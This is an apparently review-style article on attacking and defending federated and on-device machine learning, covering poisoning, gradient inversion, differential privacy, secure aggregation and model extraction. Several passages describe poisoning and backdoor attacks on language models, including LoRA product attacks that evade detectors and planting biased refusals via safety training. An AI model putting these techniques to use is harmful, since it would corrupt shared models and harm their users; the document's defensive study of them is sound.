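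The team simulated 100 devices, 20 of them malicious, and all 100 took part in every round. The table gives the share of images that the resulting neural networks misclassified when the attacker knew only the data and models on the 20 malicious devices. One task was to recognise handwritten digits, and the other was to classify images of tissue from patients with bowel cancer.

| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | Tissue, no attack | Tissue, attack |
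|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 29% | 73% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 17% | 57% |

Flipping the labels on the same 20 devices had much less effect on the digits, with errors of 10, 7 and 16 per cent respectively. Earlier tests with such simple attacks therefore made the rules look safer than they were.

Fang and colleagues also tried two filters that test how each update affects the shared model's performance on validation images. The better filter stopped the attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not those designed for Krum. Another option was to keep the most accurate model from any point in training instead of the final one. On the digits, this reduced the median's error under attack from 28 to 11 per cent, but Krum's error was still 69 per cent.

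In the digit experiments, the attacks became effective only when the attacker controlled more than 10 to 15 per cent of the participants. In the camera fleet, that would be at least 1,000 cameras.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such numbers unrealistic. Two of the four worked at Google, whose phone keyboard uses federated learning and has about a billion installations. An attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25 per cent of its clients. They argue that someone with that many phones could earn more by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. They set the practical limit at 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, and nobody seems to have counted real attackers.

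The team then simulated untargeted attacks on fleets of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which 25 to 50 took part in each round. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks within these limits reduced accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. The loss usually stayed below 1 point even when 1 per cent of the clients were malicious. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. These results are good evidence for the researchers' conclusion that defences that need little computation are enough against untargeted attacks.

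Their claim that even plain averaging is "highly robust" is less convincing. They measured the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so if an attacker ruins the model in round 200, its accuracy in round 199 still counts. By their own account, a single huge update can ruin a plain average. A manufacturer with good test images can go back to an earlier version, but the model then stops improving. The paper's figures for the damage are also inconsistent. With 0.01 per cent malicious clients, accuracy on a handwriting task fell by 10 points according to the introduction and by about 2 according to the results.

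The limits make less sense for small fleets. One per cent of a billion phones is 10 million devices, which would cost 250 million dollars at the paper's estimate of 25 dollars each. One per cent of the example fleet is 100 cameras, which would cost 2,500 dollars at the same price. A limit of 0.01 per cent allows only one camera, so an attacker would exceed it by buying two. The attacker would still have to break into the cameras' software, but a competitor might consider that worth the effort.

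Fake clients could make an attack even cheaper. *MPAF* (2022) points out that one computer can simulate many Android phones, each fully under the attacker's control. According to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), such an attacker needs to know only the shared models that the server sends out anyway. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that production systems already block fake clients. They advise companies that cannot block them to improve their device checks before using federated learning. The two positions are compatible, since large numbers of malicious clients are plausible when enrolment is open but much less plausible when each client needs a genuine device.

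Researchers still disagree about what share of clients to assume is malicious. *BadSampler* (2024) lists up to 10 per cent as practical for data poisoning, a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) supports lower figures and criticises studies that fix the number of malicious clients in each round. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 to be 99 per cent sure that the server picks at least four malicious ones in a round. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack in which the malicious clients do not have to collude.

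Backdoors are a more serious gap in the case for defences that need little computation, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that reduce general accuracy. The 8 malicious clients in the word-prediction experiment were 0.01 per cent of the total, exactly the limit for model poisoning. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) adds that attackers can adapt backdoor updates to pass defences based on size or statistics.

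The camera manufacturer should therefore begin with factory keys, a cap on reported images and norm clipping, which all require few resources. It could also use a trimmed mean that removes the five highest and five lowest values. If 1 per cent of the cameras were malicious, more than five would appear in the same round only about once in 2,000 rounds. Malicious values can still bias the result even when they are trimmed, as the attack by Fang and colleagues shows, but one or two malicious cameras in 100 have far less effect than 20.

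Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely when a group of hospitals trains a model together, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their systems. However, if only ten hospitals take part, an intruder in one of them controls a tenth of the clients in every round.

### Fine-tuning language models together

Language models need an additional check because clients usually send their updates in compressed form. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and each client trains two much smaller tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, whose product is the change to the model. For a table of 3,000 by 3,000 weights, *A* and *B* might contain 24,000 numbers each, so the client sends 48,000 numbers instead of 9 million.

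Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that common systems receive *A* and *B* separately and never check their product. Suppose *A* and *B* are single numbers, and honest clients send either 1 and −1 or −1 and 1, so the product is always −1. If an attacker sends 1 and 1, each value looks ordinary, but their product has the wrong sign. The real attack applies this idea to large tables of numbers. It worked on several language models, including LLaMA and GPT-2, without training data or coordination between clients, and standard anomaly detectors missed it.

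The server could multiply each client's *A* and *B* tables together before checking them, but this would use the memory and computing time that LoRA was meant to save. If the server averages all the *A* tables and all the *B* tables separately, it should also check the product of the two averages, because that product mixes one client's *A* with another client's *B*.

Attackers can also make a language model less fair. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) plants biased refusals by misusing safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. If the camera manufacturer began to fine-tune its language model across homes, an attacker could try to make it refuse to describe certain visitors. In the experiment, each client had 500 examples of instructions and answers, 3 per cent of which were safety training. When 10 per cent of clients were malicious, the refusal rate was 58.75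 per cent with poisoned data and 66.25 per cent with manipulated updates. It stayed below 10 per cent in another configuration with the same share of malicious clients, so the danger varies greatly with the set-up.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) suggests a defence based on the LoRA updates. It reports that older defences are often unstable with the large updates of language models, but that updates from honest and malicious clients differ recognisably. This finding seems to conflict with the attack by Dong and colleagues, which went undetected. A likely explanation is that a detector can learn to recognise the kinds of attack its designers simulated, while a new attack may leave different traces.

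### Training without a single aggregator

All these defences depend on one server receiving every contribution, or at least every total. Large systems may instead use a hierarchy, in which local aggregators combine the updates from nearby devices and pass the results upwards. Wingarz and colleagues list this arrangement as an open challenge because no aggregator has a complete view.

Suppose the camera manufacturer sets up 100 regional aggregators with 100 cameras each. An attacker with 100 cameras controls 1 per cent of the fleet. If these are spread evenly, each region has only one, too few to shift its median much. If the attacker registers 51 of them in the same region, that majority determines the region's median. The central server may still reject the result as an outlier. But if homes receive the regional model before then, a burglar interested in only that neighbourhood already has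 the poisoned model running in its cameras.

If a device reports to two aggregators, it can also send an honest update to one and a malicious update to the other. Neither aggregator can detect the discrepancy unless the system lets them compare what they received. Each device could sign its updates, and the aggregators could exchange short fingerprints of them. Two different signed updates for the same round would then prove that the device cheated. But this only works if devices are supposed to send the same update to every aggregator, and it would not catch a device that sends the same malicious update to both.

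Fully decentralised learning has no central aggregator. *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, by Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, describes networks in which devices exchange updates directly with their neighbours. Such a network can keep working when some devices fail, but every device has to defend itself. According to *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), plain averaging between neighbours fails under attack, and existing robust methods that limit communication need a highly connected network so that honest devices can still reach one another.

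The paper proposes that devices request models from randomly chosen peers instead of accepting whatever others send, which prevents an attacker from flooding a chosen victim. If 1 per cent of 10,000 cameras are malicious and a camera requests models from 10 random peers, the chance that at least five are malicious is less than one in 40 million. The calculation assumes a trustworthy list of peers, so fake clients remain a problem. At 5 megabytes per model, each camera would also have to download 50 megabytes per round and run the robust averaging itself.

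## Keeping personal data from leaking

Most checks for poisoned contributions require the server to read each client's update. Each client computes its update from its own data, so an attacker who sees the update can sometimes reconstruct that data.

In the simplest case, a server can recover a client's image from the gradient by division. Suppose one unit in a model's first layer receives three pixels and computes *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*, where *b* is a weight that multiplies no pixel. If the error changes at a rate *d* with respect to *z*, the gradient is *dx*₁, *dx*₂ and *dx*₃ for the first three weights and *d* for *b*. With pixels of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and a *d* of −0.4, the gradient is −0.08, −0.36, −0.20 and −0.40. Dividing each of the first three numbers by the last gives the pixels. A client usually sends new weights instead of a gradient, but after a single training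 step the server can recover the gradient by subtracting the new weights from the old ones and dividing by the step size.

When a client trains on several images at once, the gradient is averaged over them, so the division gives a blend of the images. However, many units are inactive for most images, and an image adds nothing to the gradient of a unit it doesn't activate. If only one image activates a unit, the division still returns that image exactly.

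### Reconstructing images from an update

Most image models begin with layers that reuse the same weights across the whole picture, so division is not enough to recover the image. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced an attack that searches for the image instead. The attacker needs the client's gradient *g*\* and the model the client started from, and the aggregator has both.

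The attacker starts with an image of random noise and a guessed label, and calculates the gradient *g*(*x*, *y*) that this pair would produce. Keeping the model's weights fixed, the attacker then changes the pixels and the label slightly to reduce the squared distance ‖*g*(*x*, *y*) − *g*\*‖² from the client's gradient *g*\*. After thousands of repetitions, the guess may look like the client's image, because images that produce nearly the same gradient are often nearly the same. Later versions of the attack work out the label first and favour smooth images, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

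Wingarz and colleagues note that gradient inversion attacks sometimes recover every pixel of an image or every word fragment of a text. A device's neighbours can carry out these attacks in a network without an aggregator. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have extended them to large batches, to leakage that builds up over many rounds, and to language models.

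### Tests under realistic conditions

The first demonstrations used small, shallow models and a single training step. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested the attack on a larger classifier with federated averaging. The clients made one to five passes over their pictures, in batches of 1 to 16, before sending anything. The typical error per pixel was about 17 to 30 per cent of the full brightness range, even though the pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels and the attacker knew their labels. The error was about 8 per cent when the attacker had the gradient of a single step on four pictures with different labels.

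Guo and colleagues recommend large batches for protection and derive a limit on the attacker's error that rises with the square root of the batch size. Their test of federated averaging does not show this pattern. When the server could simulate the client's training exactly, it reconstructed pictures better from batches of 16 than from single pictures. This may be because smaller batches mean more training steps per pass over the data, although going from one pass to five hardly changed the result. The test supports local training as a protection more clearly than any particular batch size.

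Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested modern classifiers and three object detectors, which are closer to the example camera's vision model. All three detectors resisted the attacks when clients trained in the usual way. The smallest, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable only when clients trained with a setting meant for inference, which normalises each image using stored averages instead of those of the current batch. They concluded that reconstructing images by matching gradients "appears improbable" in modern configurations, even from a single image.

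The researchers took care to ensure that a failed attack was not just a weak one. With YOLOv8-nano, for example, the distance that guides the search varied by only about one ten-billionth, so an attack with ordinary numerical precision would have failed even if the data were exposed. But they excluded attackers who already know what the clients' images tend to look like, and servers that tamper with the model. Several of the researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software and benefits from reassuring results.

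*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) returns to exact calculation, as in the division above, and adds a method borrowed from error-correcting codes. Once the attacker has recovered one image, they can subtract its contribution from the mixture, which may expose the next. The paper reports that an attacker who only watches recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128. Guo and colleagues had described exact calculation as a method for malicious servers, which clients can detect, and had told users who follow their advice that they need not worry about current attacks. That assurance no longer holds for clients that send the gradient of a single step. The reported results do not cover clients that train for several steps. They also do not contradict the finding of Valadi and colleagues,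 which concerns only gradient matching.

The example manufacturer can therefore reduce the risk by having each camera train for several steps on at least a set number of images. It should also train the vision model centrally before the cameras start training it. *CENSOR* (2025) finds that most of the risk comes in the first few passes of training, and Guo and colleagues explain that different images produce more similar gradients once a model is well trained.

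None of this stops a malicious server from sending clients a model designed to leak their data. One method adjusts the weights so that all images but one produce a gradient near zero. The average gradient then reveals that image. Clients can check the model for such changes, which can protect households from an intruder who has taken over the aggregator, but not from the manufacturer, which writes the checking software.

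Uncertainty about these attacks has already hindered a medical project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that an attacker might recover personal information from the model's weights, and the project was not extended. The pilot used tables of patient data, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings on images apply to other kinds of data.

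### Learning facts without recovering the data

An attacker may need only one fact about a household. Wingarz and colleagues describe several attacks that infer such facts, and the table shows how they apply to the example cameras.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Property inference | A general fact about the data, such as whether a child lives in the home | The camera's updates; the finished model is enough for facts about the whole fleet |
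| Membership inference | Whether a particular picture was in the training data | The picture and the model's answers; weights or updates improve the attack |
| Source inference | Which camera contributed the picture | The picture and each camera's separate update |
| Model inversion | A typical or averaged example, such as a face that the model links to a name | The finished model |

Membership inference works because training reduces a model's error on the training examples. If the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 for one picture and 0.80 for a similar one, an attacker would guess that the first was in the training data. In federated learning, the attacker can watch this error fall over many rounds. A malicious participant can also submit updates that raise the error on a chosen picture, then check whether another client's training lowers it again.

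Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices*, tested a related attack on models that recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from motion sensors. A curious server targeted one wearer and made sure that this person took part in the first training round. It already held some motion records from the target and from other people. It ran these through the model uploaded by the target's device, then trained a second model to tell the two groups apart by how confident the first model's answers were. On new records from the target and one or two others, the attack's final accuracy ranged from 66 to 92 per cent across five datasets.

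Tsiatsikas and colleagues report the 92 per cent as a membership inference result. But Chen and colleagues tried to identify whose record it was, whether or not the device had trained on it, which is closer to source inference. Chen and colleagues also tried two defences that discourage a model from memorising its training data, but these helped little, and the attack's highest accuracy came from a run that used both.

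### Why average accuracy misleads

Even at 92 per cent accuracy, how far the attacker can trust a result depends on how many of the records belong to the target. In the experiment, about half did. The percentages for the most accurate run fit a test set of 191 records, in which the attack recognised 89 of the target's 95 and wrongly attributed 9 of the other 96 to the target, a false-positive rate of about 9 per cent.

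Now suppose an attacker obtains 10,000 records, of which 10 belong to the target. At the same rates, the attack would find about 9 of them and wrongly pick out more than 900 others, so only about 1 in 100 of the records it picked out would belong to the target.

Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 990 members and for 1,000 non-members. Its accuracy is 50.25 per cent, barely better than chance, even though it exposes ten people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends measuring how many members an attack identifies while wrongly labelling very few non-members as members, such as 1 in 1,000. Chen and colleagues do not report this figure, and their test sets are too small to measure it.

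### When device and cloud share the model

Some hybrid systems run the first layers of a model on the device and send the intermediate results, known as features, to a server that runs the rest. The original picture never leaves the device. Dong, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, showed that this arrangement gives much less privacy than engineers had assumed.

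The attacker knows the weights of the layers on the device but has no real training images. The attacker first creates 10,000 artificial images whose statistics match averages stored in the model, then trains a small inverse model for one block of layers at a time. The chained inverse models turn features back into a picture in a single pass. The attack recovered recognisable images from the features after 42 layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. With a different model, the typical error after 21 of its 22 blocks was about 11 per cent of the brightness range.

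Adding noise to the features was a poor defence, because the reconstructed pictures were still clearly recognisable even when the noise reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 20 per cent. When the device ran every layer and the attacker had only the final scores, the reconstructions showed only the main colour. A manufacturer should therefore protect features as carefully as photographs, or finish the inference on the device and send only the answer.

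### What differential privacy promises

The defences so far make known attacks harder, and a better attack may defeat them. Differential privacy instead limits what any attacker can learn, however clever. A randomised procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

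The parameter *ε* (epsilon) limits how much more likely any output can become because one person took part. The limit is about 2.7 times as likely when *ε* is 1 and about 2,980 times when *ε* is 8. Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a household's data were in the training set. Leaving *δ* aside, the output can raise this to at most 0.27 per cent when *ε* is 1, but to 75 per cent when *ε* is 8.

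The definition also limits membership inference at low false-positive rates. If an attack wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 non-members as members, an *ε* of 1 guarantees that it finds at most 0.27 per cent of members, while an *ε* of 8 allows up to 99.97 per cent. Real attacks usually find far fewer members than the definition permits, so a model with an *ε* of 8 may still resist them even though its formal guarantee is weak.

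The parameter *δ* (delta) allows for rare failures and must be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. With 10,000 cameras, a *δ* of 1 in 10,000 would permit a procedure that picks one camera at random and publishes all its data.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the manufacturer protects single images and a household contributes 300, the guarantee for the household is far weaker. For home cameras, the manufacturer should protect everything that one camera contributes as a single unit.

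### Who adds the noise

To make federated averaging differentially private, each camera clips its update to a maximum length, as in the defence against poisoning. Enough random noise is then added to hide any single clipped update.

With central noise, the server adds noise to the total of the updates. Suppose that 100 cameras take part, each update has a maximum length of 1, and the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 1. After the server divides the total by 100, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. This protects the data from anyone who sees the resulting model, but not from the server, which has seen every update.

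With local noise, each camera adds noise to its data before sending it, so privacy doesn't depend on trusting the server. If each camera adds as much noise as the server did, the 100 portions partly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of 10. The noise on the average then has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times as much as with central noise. This is the main reason local noise reduces accuracy more.

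Even central noise can be much larger than the average update from a small fleet. The vision model has 5 million weights, and noise of 0.01 on each adds up to a vector of length 22, while the average update has a length of at most 1. Noise partly cancels out over many rounds, but the manufacturer would still need many more cameras in each round. If all 10,000 took part, the noise would have a length of about 0.2. The manufacturer could also train fewer parameters. *A Survey* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models on mobile devices, mentions systems that combine differential privacy with small LoRA updates. With 48,000 trained parameters and 100 devices, the noise would have a length of about 2.

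### Setting noise without seeing the data

Wingarz and colleagues describe choosing how much noise to add as an open challenge. Methods that add only as much as necessary need access to all the training data, and collecting that data would create a new privacy risk.

Clipping limits every camera's influence in advance, so the manufacturer can calculate how much noise the privacy guarantee needs without knowing anything about the images. Without that knowledge, however, a good clipping length is hard to choose. If the clipping length is 1 and most updates have a length of 0.1, the noise is ten times larger than necessary. If most updates have a length of 10, clipping removes most of what the cameras learned.

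*Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) lets devices help set the limit on the length of their updates. Each device sends one bit indicating whether its update was shorter than the current limit. The server adds noise to the count of shorter updates and adjusts the limit until, for example, half of the updates fall below it. A single bit reveals little about a device, and the noise helps protect that information too.

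This works when one server can count all the devices. It is harder with several aggregators, because a camera's privacy loss grows each time it contributes, and there may be no aggregator that knows the total. Wingarz and colleagues mention hierarchical schemes in which participants add more noise as needed, but object that these often just move the problem to an intermediary whom everyone has to trust. A camera could track its own privacy loss and stop contributing when it reaches a limit. This would protect its owner even if no aggregator knew the total, but would lose data from the most active homes.

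### What companies disclose

There are few published figures on how much privacy deployed systems provide. Apple's technical overview from around 2017 gives an *ε* of 2 for types of health data, 4 for emoji statistics (with one contribution a day) and 8 for new words typed on the keyboard. Because the phone adds the noise, the guarantee holds even against Apple. But the keyboard may contribute new words twice a day, which raises the daily total to 16 and the factor *e^ε* to almost 9 million, and the overview sets no limit on the total over a longer period.

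*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Google researchers McMahan and Thakurta (2022), reports a privacy loss of 0.81 for a model that predicts the next word in Spanish on Google's phone keyboard. That figure is on a different scale and corresponds to an *ε* of about 9 with a *δ* of 1 in 10 billion. It covers everything that one device contributed to the model's training, not just one day's contribution. However, Google's server adds the noise.

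Similar values of *ε*, here 8 and about 9, do not mean that the two systems offer similar protection. To make the values comparable, each company also has to state *δ*, the unit it protects, the period covered and who adds the noise. Both companies chose values at which the formal guarantee is weak, so much of the practical protection comes from other measures, such as removing identifiers or discarding updates after use.

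### Hiding updates with cryptography

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any of them. Suppose that three cameras want to submit 2, 5 and −1 for one weight. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one camera adds and the other subtracts. If the first and second cameras share 40, the first and third share −15, and the second and third share 22, the cameras send

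2 + 40 − 15 = 27, 5 − 40 + 22 = −13 and −1 + 15 − 22 = −8.

Each number looks random, but their sum is 6, the same as the sum of the original values. Real protocols also let the remaining cameras cancel the secrets of a camera that loses its connection. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) measured the additional traffic. With 1,024 clients and about a million values, each client sent 1.73 times as much data as without protection. With 16,384 clients and about 17 million values, the factor was 1.98.

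A server that controls 99 of the 100 cameras in a round can still subtract their updates from the sum and read the last one. Guo and colleagues also describe the LOKI attack, in which a malicious server sends each client a slightly different model so that it can separate their contributions within the sum. Xu and colleagues list secure aggregation as a defence against model inversion, but it does not protect a finished model. The cameras can partly address this by each adding a little noise before masking. If each of the 100 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1, as with central noise, but the server never receives an unprotected update.

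Secure aggregation is a special case of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The general form can also run a model on an input that the model's owner never sees, but this is slow and requires a lot of data traffic. With the method in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN Transformations* (Liu, Juuti and colleagues, 2017), classifying one 32-by-32-pixel picture took about nine minutes and 9 gigabytes of traffic. Later systems are faster, but a battery-powered camera still could not work this way.

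Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. If each camera encrypts its update, the server can produce an encrypted sum that only the holder of the key can read. In *CryptoNets* (2016), a server classified encrypted images of handwritten digits in batches of up to 4,096. Each batch took about 250 seconds, whether it held one image or thousands. Wingarz and colleagues warn that someone who cannot read an encrypted number may still be able to alter it, so the method by itself protects only against a server that follows the rules.

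Tang, Hu and colleagues' ranking of the methods in *A Survey on Securing Image-Centric Edge Intelligence* fits these measurements. Differential privacy needs the least computation and communication, homomorphic encryption needs the most computation, and multiparty computation replaces much of that computation with communication.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | What remains exposed | Main cost |
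|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central noise | One camera's influence on the model | Anyone who receives the model | Every update, to the server | Some accuracy |
| Local noise | The content of each update | The server and everyone else | Patterns across many cameras | Much more accuracy |
| Secure aggregation | Single updates | The server | The sum and the finished model | Up to about twice the traffic |
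| General multiparty computation | All inputs | The other parties, unless too many collude | The result | Heavy traffic |
| Homomorphic encryption | Updates or inputs | The server doing the calculation | The result, to whoever holds the key | Heavy computation |

### Inspecting updates that nobody may read

Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption hide an attacker's update along with everyone else's. Because the server can read only the sum of the updates, it cannot calculate their median, discard outliers, compare updates or clip them. The cameras have to clip their own updates, and an attacker who controls a camera's software will skip that step. Wingarz and colleagues see a direct contradiction between such server-side defences and the participants' need for privacy.

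They see local noise as one possible solution, since the server can still examine each noisy update. In the example fleet, however, the noise would hide almost all of the update. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each of 5 million weights has a length of about 2,200, compared with at most 1 for the update itself, so two identical malicious updates would look unrelated. Differential privacy can still limit poisoning, but mainly because clipping restricts each camera's influence.

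Another approach adds zero-knowledge proofs to secure aggregation. With such a proof, a camera can show the server that its hidden update is no longer than the limit without revealing anything else about the update. *RoFL* (2021), a system by Burkhalter, Lycklama and colleagues, enforces limits on encrypted updates this way. This stops an attacker from submitting a change of 8 for a weight that should move by 0.08. Like ordinary clipping, however, it only slows down a backdoor attack. Each camera also has to compute a proof that covers millions of numbers.

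The server could instead inspect sums of updates from small groups. For example, it could divide 100 cameras at random into ten groups of ten and take the median of the ten sums. One malicious camera spoils only its own group's sum. If 1 per cent of the fleet is malicious, only about one round in 300 includes the five or more malicious cameras needed to spoil half of the groups. The drawback is that each household's update is hidden among 10 instead of 100. Also, ten malicious cameras in a round would usually spoil six or seven groups, whereas they would be a small minority if the server could compare individual updates.

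Two servers run by separate organisations could also apply a robust rule together through multiparty computation. Each would hold one random-looking part of every update, which it could not read alone. But comparing all pairs of 100 updates, as Multi-Krum does, takes about 25 billion multiplications per round for the vision model, and each would be far slower than an ordinary multiplication. The households would also have to trust the two organisations not to collude. A trusted execution environment on the server avoids most of the slowdown by inspecting readable updates in an isolated part of the processor, but the updates stay private only if side channels do not expose them there.

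For the example fleet, the best compromise seems to be group sums with factory keys and a little noise from each device. Simple clipping on the cameras would stop accidents and careless attackers, and the manufacturer could add length proofs if its hardware can compute them. Ten hospitals would have fewer options. Splitting them into pairs would hide almost nothing, because each hospital could subtract its own update from the pair's sum and read its partner's. The hospitals may do better to send readable updates to an aggregator bound by contract, or to give up inspecting updates and rely on testing the finished model.

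## Protecting the stored model from copying and tampering

Each of the example cameras is sold with both trained models in storage, and its software must be able to turn the stored data into working weights. An owner with full control of the camera can watch or interfere with this process. Protections for the stored models can make copying and tampering harder, but each one stops only some attackers.

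### Four routes to a copy

The easiest way to copy a stored model is to unpack the software that contains it. A phone app arrives as a compressed package that anyone can download and open. The model inside is usually a separate file, which a general program called an inference engine reads and runs. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that developers rely on a few engines, most of them open source, and that each engine's files have recognisable features. An attacker can search the package for those features.

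Encryption hides the features, but an ordinary inference engine cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt the model and hold it in memory. An attacker who runs the app on their own phone can copy the model from memory.

A developer can also compile the model into machine instructions for a particular type of chip, so that the package contains no separate model file. To recover the model, an attacker then needs a decompiler, a program that reconstructs the model's calculations and weights from those instructions.

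An attacker who cannot access the weights can still query the model with many pictures, record the answers and train a substitute on them. The substitute has different weights but behaves much like the original. If the vision model takes a twentieth of a second per picture, an owner who can feed pictures straight into the camera's software could label about 1.7 million a day.

*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a determined attacker moves from one route to the next. If the developer encrypts the package, the attacker reads the model from memory. If the developer moves the calculation into an isolated part of the processor, the attacker tries side channels, and if those reveal nothing useful, queries the model. Blocking one route therefore helps only to the extent that the next one takes more skill, time or equipment.

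### What the app-store studies measured

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Their software searched the packages for inference engines and model files, and found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone. To detect encryption, it measured how random each file's bytes were, since encrypted data look almost perfectly random, unlike ordinary model files. In 602 of these apps (41 per cent), the models were not encrypted.

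Protection rates differed widely between stores. On Google Play, only 26 per cent of the 178 apps with models protected them, compared with 66 per cent of the 1,131 from 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store. That store supplied more than three quarters of all the apps with models, so the overall average is much higher than the rate on Google Play.

The team then tested whether encryption protected the models. They tried 82 apps on their own phones and got the AI feature to start in 29. Some of the others would not install or required a local bank account. The team recovered decrypted models from 18 of the 29, which is 62 per cent, although the paper reports 66. Many developers buy their models from the same suppliers, so the 18 models affected 347 apps. One loan app had encrypted its models twice, and the researchers still found them decrypted in memory.

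Sun and colleagues informed 12 companies and received five replies. One company had not known that its models could leak, and another was waiting for hardware that could protect them.

According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a later, larger study by Nayan's team analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and successfully extracted 48.8 per cent of all models and 33.8 per cent of distinct ones from the app packages. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also write that the team extracted 16,500 models. This is probably a mistake, because Nayan and colleagues give 16,500 as the number of apps in a different study, from 2019.

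Their work also shows that laboratory attacks are far from practice. Of the 25 published attacks they list, 10 had public code and they could reproduce 8, including only 2 of the 14 that observe side channels or traffic between a device's components. An attack without public code may still work, but few attackers could repeat it without great effort. They also found that published methods can perform worse on real models than their papers report. In a conference presentation, Nayan and colleagues concluded that many defences have similar weaknesses.

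Reading memory and unpacking apps take far less effort, and researchers have automated much of the work. DeMistify, a 2024 tool described by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, finds a model in an app and identifies the smallest part of the app's code needed to run it. It then generates scripts that run this code and bypass restrictions such as licence checks. The attacker does not have to understand the encryption, because the app's own code can decrypt the model. DeMistify made the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83 per cent) reusable.

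These percentages measure different things, so they do not form a trend. Sun's 41 per cent is the share of apps without encryption, Nayan's 48.8 per cent is a share of models, and DeMistify's 83 per cent is the share of apps whose models a tool could use. All three show that someone with modest skills could often copy a model from a phone app.

### Why compiling a model does not hide it

Many phone apps store their models in an inference-only format. Engines that read it cannot calculate gradients, which an attacker needs for a white-box attack. Developers might therefore expect such a model to be as hard to attack as one whose weights are secret.

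In a 2024 study, Tsiatsikas and colleagues tested this expectation with REOM, a tool that converts these models into a format that supports gradients. They report that it converted 92.6 per cent of 244 models from real apps. White-box attacks on the converted models succeeded in 89 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for black-box attacks. The original files already contained the weights and lacked only a way to calculate gradients.

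Quantisation does not hide the weights either. Guyomard and colleagues give the formula for undoing it,

*w* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*),

where *q* is the stored whole number, *s* is the size of one rounding step and *z* is the whole number that stands for zero. If *s* is 0.1 and *z* is 0, a stored 3 becomes 0.3. The attacker does not recover the original 0.3172, but 0.3 is what the device uses. The values of *s* and *z* have to be in the file because the device also needs them.

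An attacker gains less from the weights than the gap between 89 and 10 per cent suggests, because 10 per cent is low for a black-box attack. Another study in the same review collected answers from ten real apps, trained substitute models on them and used the substitutes to prepare misleading inputs. These fooled the original models 67 per cent of the time on average. The two studies used different models, so their figures are not directly comparable, but a developer should not count on secret weights to keep an attack's success rate at 10 per cent.

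Models compiled into machine instructions are harder to read. The compiler turns each operation, such as adding two tables of numbers, into a separate function, and it may merge several operations to save time. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents a decompiler that uses a language model to recognise which operation a function performs. The decompiler also runs the compiled program and observes its memory to find how the functions connect and which weights they use. It can run the program on almost any input, because every input passes through the whole model.

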